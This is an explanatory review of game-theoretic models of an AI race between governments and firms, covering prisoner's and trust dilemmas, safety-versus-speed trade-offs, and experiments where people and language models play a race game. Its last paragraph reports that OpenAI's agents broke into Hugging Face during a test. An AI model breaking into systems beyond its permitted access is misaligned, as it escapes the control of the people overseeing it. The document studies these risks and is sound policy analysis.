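Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan is Alibaba's, but American officials are likely to ask whether the Chinese state backs it. American policy is also hard to interpret. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race. But it tightened the rules on overseas data centres in November 2026.

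### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the American research organisation RAND, built a model that can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Two countries choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace that takes effort away from reducing risk. One country will build AGI first and receive a payoff of *A*. The other gets *B*, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict.

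Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The table gives a country's expected payoff for two values of *c*.

| Outcome for a country | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 14 |

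Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, whatever its rival does. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 0.2 × 80 = 16. When *c* is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 16, it is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

If the cost *c* is just above 16, the two countries still need to trust each other a lot. With these payoffs, a country should stay at the baseline only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also stay there is above 16/*c*. That threshold is 80 percent when *c* is 20, about 53 percent when *c* is 30, and only 10 percent when *c* is 160.

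Chicken and harmony cannot arise under these assumptions, because the first country to accelerate causes the whole loss, *c*. Its rival loses *c* either way, so it loses nothing more by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues accept that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. If the second adds a further loss, *d*, the game becomes chicken when *c* is below 16 and *d* is above 16, and harmony when both are above 16. Whether a state should follow a reckless rival therefore depends on how much danger its own acceleration would add.

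AGI takes years to develop, so Abraham and colleagues also model its development as a series of rounds. The game ends when AGI arrives, and until then each country earns a return on ordinary AI progress. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, so that on average nine rounds pass before the one in which it arrives. In each of those nine, a country earns 5 if both stay at the baseline, 3 if both accelerate, and 7 if it accelerates alone. Let *c* be 10, which makes the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma.

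If each country chooses its pace once and never changes it, accelerating alone is worth 66 + 9 × 7 = 129 and joint restraint is worth 60 + 9 × 5 = 105, so both accelerate. But if each country threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does, a country that accelerates first gets the return of 7 for at most one round. Its expected total falls to about 82, so staying at the baseline is better.

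The threat works only if joint restraint also gives both countries a high payoff in the meantime. If each country earned 3 a round from joint restraint and 5 from joint acceleration, cooperating would be worth 87 and breaking away about 98, so the threat would fail. Companies whose customers pay for the newest model may face payoffs closer to these. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up.

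The most important assumption is that both governments see the same benefits and risks. If one thinks *c* is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the less worried government accelerates whatever its rival does, and the more worried one then does better by accelerating too. A government that becomes convinced of the danger therefore has reason to convince its rival. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them and knows that the other does.

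The paper lists several other simplifications. Governments in the model can direct their companies, and speed always raises both the danger and the chance of winning. In practice, an accident caused by haste could turn the public against AI and slow the country that hurried. The model also combines the rewards of inventing AGI with those of spreading its use through an economy. The United States may care more about building the best models and China more about using them widely, in which case they are partly competing for different rewards.

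Root (2026), also at RAND, reaches a bleaker result for the one-shot game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support restraint, so the two models together give no reason to expect that time alone will calm a race. The models agree more closely about the effect of danger, as Root finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others, could create conditions for cooperation.

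### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds two beliefs behind the case for racing should expect a race to be self-defeating. The first belief is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either belief.

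If an American project could soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, Beijing would have reason to attack it before it was finished. China would not see the threat if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but outsiders can watch data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win the race. In that case the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use to work on safety.

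Theft creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the project's results, the American lead disappears, and if it cannot, an attack becomes more attractive.

The same beliefs also imply that loss of control is more likely and more harmful. A leader gains a decisive advantage most easily if its system improves very suddenly, because rivals could copy or obstruct slower progress. But sudden improvement also makes a system hardest to control. A system that could defeat the armies of other great powers would also leave its own country defenceless against it if control failed.

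Even an AI system that obeys its operators could undo the benefits of winning the race, because anyone with enough power to dominate China also has enough to dominate Congress and the courts.

This argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who expects both a sudden leap and a decisive advantage. It is much weaker against the White House's view of the race as a contest over markets and standards. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

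They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, but the dangers of a joint race are not enough to show this, because joint restraint is better than a joint race in a prisoner's dilemma too. In a trust dilemma, joint restraint must also be better than racing alone. A lone racer could still lose control of its system or fall under the rule of the people who operate it, though it would have more time to prevent both. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that states want only to survive. If a state is safe when nobody builds superintelligence, winning offers it nothing that would justify the risk. A government that seeks technological dominance, as Trump's does, may see more to gain.

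Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But they count being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst outcomes for a state. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, the state should hold back only if it sees more than about a 72 percent chance that its rival will.

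Another of their examples shows how a state that fears catastrophe may still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States is close to building it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. Washington considers all of these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would stop if an agreement cut the risk from China to below 10 percent, so it does not need to be certain that China will comply.

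Leaders may also not believe that superintelligence is possible. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. That would make them less inclined to attack a rival's project, but also less careful with their own.

### How costly a catastrophe must be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad loss of control has to be before self-interest leads states to pause. They build on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but allow a catastrophe to cost more than victory is worth. Their model has five quantities:

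- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage, which is zero when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, falls on both states, so each gets −*C* if control fails.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far a small lead or a burst of speed decides the winner.
- Safety, *s*, is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

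Racing therefore carries a 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the model, a pause removes all of this risk, but the surveys concern advanced AI in general and do not show how much of it a pause would remove.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.2, this raises an even chance of winning to about 68 percent. Losing has a payoff of zero, so if *W* and *C* are both 1, the expected payoff from racing alone is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.475. The table gives this payoff and the others at parity.

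| Payoff to a state | *C* = 0.5 | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.526 | 0.475 | 0.272 |
| Both race | 0.350 | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.015 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Harmony |

At parity, the game changes at two values of *C*. Once *C* reaches *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1, pausing becomes the best response to a rival that pauses. Once *C* reaches 0.85*W*(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) / 0.3 − 1, pausing becomes the best response even to a rival that races. The next table gives both thresholds for σ = 0.2.

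| Winner's advantage | Both race | Trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | *C* below 0.76 | *C* from 0.76 to 2.16 | *C* above 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.7 | *C* below 0.23 | *C* from 0.23 to 1.22 | *C* above 1.22 |

Pausing is easier when losing would do less harm. The trust required varies greatly within the middle range. With *W* at 1, a state should be about 70 percent sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself when *C* is 1, but only 6 percent sure when *C* is 2.

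With *W* at 1, a *C* of 2.16 means catastrophe is about twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. Most people who take human extinction seriously would put *C* much higher. A government that races anyway may think the risk is far below 15 percent, or it may regard defeat by its rival as almost as bad as extinction.

With a capability gap (Δ) of 0.2, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. For *C* between about 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion, and in this case only the laggard needs persuading to pause. Trump claims a lead of a year or more but refuses to slow down. If the model is right about leaders, his government must see a low cost or a low risk of catastrophe.

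Greater uncertainty (σ) makes restraint easier at parity. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while *W* stays at 1, the two thresholds rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 1.59 and 8.86, because racing then has more effect on who wins. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one side always builds superintelligence, so σ affects only which side does, although they describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

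They also argue that states increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park that November, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes. This is better evidence about researchers and the public than about the governments that now have to decide. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

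In this model, states choose between building superintelligence with maximum caution and building it hastily. When both "pause", one of them still builds it, and does so safely, so the pause is not a lasting ban. Each gets a payoff of 0.5 because it has an even chance of winning. A state that pauses while its rival races still has a 32 percent chance of building the technology first, which is why pausing alone can be worthwhile.

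Under a real ban, a state that holds back builds nothing. Suppose *W* is 1 and both states value a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory. A state that breaks the ban alone is sure to win and has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Keeping the ban is better only if *C* is above about 2.33, whereas the threshold for the pause is 0.76. If the rival breaks the ban, the state does better by racing however large *C* is, because holding back gives up its chance of winning without making the rival's system any safer. A ban therefore always depends on each government trusting the other to keep it, even if both greatly fear the technology.

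How much each state values a world without superintelligence matters as much as *C*. Katzke and Futerman's states want only to survive, so they would value that world at 1, as highly as victory. They would keep a ban that they trusted their rival to keep, even if catastrophe were no worse than defeat. A government that counted on superintelligence to reverse its decline would value that world much less and have more reason to break the ban.

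## How competition trades safety for speed

A government can usually trade safety for speed by degrees. It decides how many months its developers spend on testing, how many chips go to safety research, and which warning signs justify delaying a release. The RAND model and the one by Roussel and colleagues reduce these decisions to a choice between fast and slow. Other researchers let each side choose any level of safety from none to complete, so they can calculate how much competition reduces it. That reduction could be large. Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

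### A model in which teams choose their safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that several later ones extend. It works as follows:

- Chance gives each team a capability, *c*, between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
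- The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1.

Enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the difference between winning and a disaster. If a team values winning at 100, losing at −100 and a disaster at −1,000, its enmity is 200/1,100, or about 0.18. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

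The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is 0.1, a team can overcome any rival's lead by giving up a tenth of its safety. If µ is 5, many leads are too large to overcome even by dropping every precaution.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 1.5. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of µ/(2*e*), or 0.75, in equilibrium. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, and each extra win would be worth 0.75, for a gain of 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it would be 0.01 less safe, for a loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team gains by changing. At that safety level, the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

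If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), which here is half its capability. Weak teams take more risk because they seldom win and so seldom benefit from their own precautions. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to set its safety level, *s*, low enough that the laggard does not try to win by taking more risk. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and its payoff then equals that level. Losing gives the laggard (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so it gives up if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is big enough. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level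 equals its lead, and the chance of disaster is about 52 percent.

The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and five others, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.18, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 21% | 12% |
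| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

### More teams, more enmity, more information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, has a smaller chance of winning against four rivals than against one, so it has less to lose by being careless. When everyone knows everyone's capability, extra teams add danger by shrinking the gap between the best two. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

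More enmity either makes the race more dangerous or makes no difference. Even when enmity is low, so that catastrophe is far worse than defeat (as in the second row), two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 12 percent chance of disaster, because the leader cuts corners whenever the race is close.

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge in this model. Governments cannot choose ignorance, since they know roughly how many chips and engineers their developers have, though they may not know how hard AGI is to build. They can choose whether to reveal their position to a rival. Openness is safer when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the fourth row. Secrecy is safer when capability matters a lot, because a disaster under secrecy requires every team to be weak, while under openness it requires only that the top two be close in capability. Armstrong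 and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### When the players are states

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow the state with the lower score to win by luck. In their model of two states, a quantity called decisiveness, *m*, determines how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a score 0.1 above its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 62 percent if *m* is 5 and 88 percent if *m* is 20.

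Emery-Xu and colleagues find, as Roussel and colleagues do, that races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less. They prove this for states that do not know each other's capabilities. For states that do, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one settled by luck, and in their simulations the risk falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build one, and the work became secret and hurried. In 1945 the United States tested a bomb, even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model only loosely, because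 the war also raised enmity in those years.

Learning a rival's position can raise or lower the danger. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are level. Level states cut fewer corners when luck matters more, because a small edge no longer decides the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. They think openness might have prevented the missile race of the late 1950s. The United States built quickly because it believed it was far behind. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

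The danger also grows if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, for example because both states run risky tests. Each state's caution then slows it down as much as before but reduces only part of the risk. If two states with an enmity of 1 know nothing and contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half as much safety as before. In the example with µ at 1.5, the chance of disaster rises from 25 to about 63 percent.

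In these models, states choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets them wait and learn. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or keep learning. Hasty deployment makes both victory and disaster more likely, while a state that reaches level 3 can deploy safely.

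A laggard with no real chance of winning stays out of such a race, but one that could win by gambling may be very dangerous. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, while a hasty attempt has a 39 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the attempt fails without a disaster, the laggard is no worse off than if it had waited. Gambling is then worthwhile if enmity is above 0.22. If the chance of winning is only 5 percent and the risk of disaster is the same, enmity has to be above 0.69.

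When a capable laggard catches up with a bitter rival, the danger can fall, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better. If the rivalry is milder, the laggard waits until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, nobody can wait for safer technology, so a leader whose position is known is always most reckless when the race is close.

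Making the technology safer can also backfire, because states may respond by taking more risks, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and both states rush if a hasty deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, both can hold back, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though cutting it almost to zero would make one less likely. Such advances are less likely to backfire between bitter rivals, who would rush anyway.

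### Near and distant prizes

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find in *To regulate or not* that the effect of competition depends on how far away the prize is. In their model, racers earn a little each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. Unsafe racers are 1.5 times as fast and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Racers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium, so the model shows which habits spread.

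When the prize is near, it matters far more than the income from each round. Suppose unsafe racers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but face a 60 percent risk of a setback. In the time a safe racer needs to finish, two safe racers expect half a prize each, while two unsafe racers expect 0.3 of a prize each (0.4 × 1.5 × 0.5). An unsafe racer facing a safe one expects 0.6 of a prize, and the safe one gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe habits spread. At this speed, the dilemma exists when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, safe habits spread without any rules, and below it the racers do better if everyone is unsafe. Adding more racers widens the range.

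When the prize is distant, steady income matters more, and safe racers usually do better than unsafe ones. The chance of getting caught then becomes important, because an unsafe racer who is caught earns nothing that round. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrain risk-taking in some short races but may need to encourage it in some long ones.

That advice makes sense for ordinary products but not for loss of control, because the model counts only the racers' earnings. In the model, speed is worth a setback risk of up to one in three. Han and colleagues get similar results when the racers share the harm, but they still leave out harm to people outside the race. The effect of timing applies more easily to governments. A government that comes to believe AGI is near has more reason to cut corners.

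### People and chatbots in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people in a similar race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, 44 percent of them South African and 11 percent Polish. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1.0, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine.

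The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. A winner or tied player could then lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, if every round had been unsafe.

Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect about 61, 27 or 7, depending on the maximum risk. But players had an incentive to cut corners occasionally in every version, because a player who was unsafe in one round out of nine would beat a completely safe rival, with at most a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

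Before the experiment, Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's willingness to gamble in a separate test didn't predict unsafe choices either. They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one.

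The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was not associated with more caution. All these patterns come from an unplanned analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

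*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared 340 of the human records with 420 from seven language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The paper sorted the records into eleven patterns of play. The human records included all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three, all mostly safe.

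A language model can also produce sensible-looking moves without following the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but only 22 percent of those about how a move changed the state of the race. Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was normally more reckless in last place than in the lead, but the pattern reversed when the instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks.

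Experiments with students or online recruits can test whether a race's incentives are enough to make people cut corners when they have no grudge against each other. The experiment by Domingos and Han suggests that they are, but it cannot show how often governments would do the same. A government has advisers, inspectors and laws that may slow it down, but it also has enemies and may have far more to lose by coming second. Its mistakes can kill people who took no part in the race, while a reckless player in this game risked only their own winnings. Chatbots are even weaker stand-ins for governments because their choices depend so much on the wording of their instructions, but researchers can use them to try out a game cheaply before testing it on people.

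### Does safety really cost speed?

All these models assume that developing AI more safely means developing it more slowly. One reason is that safety and capability researchers need the same chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each start with 50 percent of their chips on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. With that split, a company could double its chips for safety research by serving slightly fewer customers, which would reduce its revenue without slowing its capability research.

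Extra chips for safety research can't easily make up for lost time. In Gan's example, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its chips to safety, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. If they all faced the same limit on capability research, the period would stretch to 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts.

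The benefit of delay depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra months. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), however, both firms may race at full speed even if safety advances almost as fast as they do. Gan doubts that the White House accord will slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before by speeding up, even if the accord's audits reduce risk.

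Some safety work makes a system more useful. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files is dangerous and a bad product, and an army cannot rely on a drone that fails to turn back when ordered. A developer has reason to fix such faults even in an all-out race. The first precautions may also slow development only a little, with only the last ones slowing it a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Robert Trager and others in which states choose more safety when the trade-off works this way.

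Competition mainly threatens precautions that delay a system or limit what it can do, such as holding back a finished model for another month of tests or requiring a person to approve decisions that software could make faster. In a Cold War example from Stafford and colleagues, President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without his approval if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not stop them. He knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Altman's statement that slowing down had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage suggests that AI companies face a similar trade-off, though he had an interest in stressing the sacrifice.

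Useful safety work can increase danger if it persuades governments to deploy a system too early. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. They warned that partial safety improvements might convince governments that such weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained.

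## How incentives change as a race goes on

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once. A race to AGI could last for years, and governments would see some of what their rivals did and respond to it. A state that breaks an agreement this year can expect its rival to race next year, which may be reason enough to keep the agreement, though that reason weakens as AGI gets closer.

### Repeated play and the last round

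Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with the same payoffs as before (4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind), and each threatens to race forever once the other races. Compared with joint restraint, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If the discount factor, δ, is today's value of a payoff of 1 next year, the later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least one third. A government that values next year's payoffs only half as much as this year's would therefore still prefer to keep the agreement.

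The threat of punishment is weaker when any round may be the last, because a state that cheats may never face it. If another round follows with probability *p*, the states behave as if their discount factor were *p*δ. With δ at 0.9, they can sustain restraint if *p* is at least 37 percent. Knowing which round is the last weakens the threat further. If both states know that the game has ten rounds, both race in the tenth, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the ninth, because its rival will race in the tenth anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both race from the first.

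A prize for reaching AGI first also raises the reward for cheating. If AGI is close enough that a year of racing alone is worth 13 instead of 4, δ has to be at least 0.83 for the threat to work. With δ at 0.9, the chance of another round then has to be at least 93 percent, so the race must have more than twelve years left on average. Two governments may find restraint easy while AGI looks remote and abandon it when they think AGI is near. RAND's repeated game leaves out this change because AGI is equally likely to arrive in every round and the prize stays the same.

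These games also treat each round as a fresh start. Stafford and Trager (2022) object in *The IAEA Solution* that arms and knowledge carry over from one period to the next. A state that cheats for a year keeps what it learned, even if its rival then responds.

### Racing ahead of safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets progress accumulate. It works as follows:

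- Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
- While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good.
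- A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

If both firms pace themselves, they advance with the threshold at speed *g* and face no risk of disaster, but if both race, they advance faster until a disaster stops them.

Let α be 0.20, β be 0.10, *g* be 0.5 and the discount rate be 0.15 a year. Each firm starts at the threshold with a profit of 1 a year. If both pace, profits grow at 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 a year, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If both race, profits grow at 0.10 a year, but each firm adds the yearly risk of disaster, called the hazard, to its discount rate, so it is worth 1/(0.15 + hazard − 0.10). The table assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

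| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

Both firms do better if both pace than if both race once the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.05 here. Pacing also becomes an equilibrium at that point, but racing remains one until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)α, or 0.10, so the firms may keep racing between the two thresholds.

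The two limits differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone. If both firms slow to the threshold's speed, each gives up profit growth of 0.05 a year. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.10, because the rival keeps taking its customers. At a hazard of 0.08, two racing firms would each prefer that both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing first. In one of the paper's own examples, a leader whose rival will race regardless values waiting for the rival at 0.340 and continuing to race at 0.345, so it races for a gain of about 1.5 percent.

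At a hazard of 0.03 per year, the firms do not want an agreement, even though they run a 26 percent risk of disaster in ten years. They accept this risk because the only harm they weigh in the model is their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. When *g* is 0.9, the two limits fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.01 and 0.02. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers it would face late in the race.

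A race can also last so long that pausing is no longer worthwhile for the firms. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, which must last until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.08, two evenly matched firms that have raced for one year need a one-year pause, which is still worth more to them than racing on. After about 2.3 years of racing at the same hazard, safety has so much further to catch up that the pause would be too long and risky, and both firms do better to continue.

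Pacing is harder to begin when one firm is ahead. In the paper's pacing equilibrium, a leader close to the threshold lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance together. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing. If the model applied to states, the United States would have to give up its lead to achieve a safe pace.

Fudenberg and Koh write about firms that maximise profits and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that values its citizens' lives has more to lose in a disaster than a firm, which favours pacing. But in the race they describe, nobody ever wins outright, and a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business. A government that believes the race has a finish line expects much worse from falling behind, so it has a stronger reason to race.

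### Hidden progress

Secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation. In the yearly game, a state that can race undetected for four years gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 in each of those years, which raises the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.33 to 0.76.

AI developers can speed up in secret because they use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a fixed lag to its model between building a system and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains ground for the whole lag, and keeps that lead when its rival finds out and starts racing too. With the same numbers as before, firms keep pacing with a lag of up to about eight years when the hazard is 0.08, but only about one year when it is 0.055. Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. When the hazard is above 0.10, firms keep pacing whatever the lag,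 because the danger alone deters them from racing.

In this version of the model, a system does no harm until its maker deploys it. That is too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory could shorten the lag by reporting on its unreleased systems.

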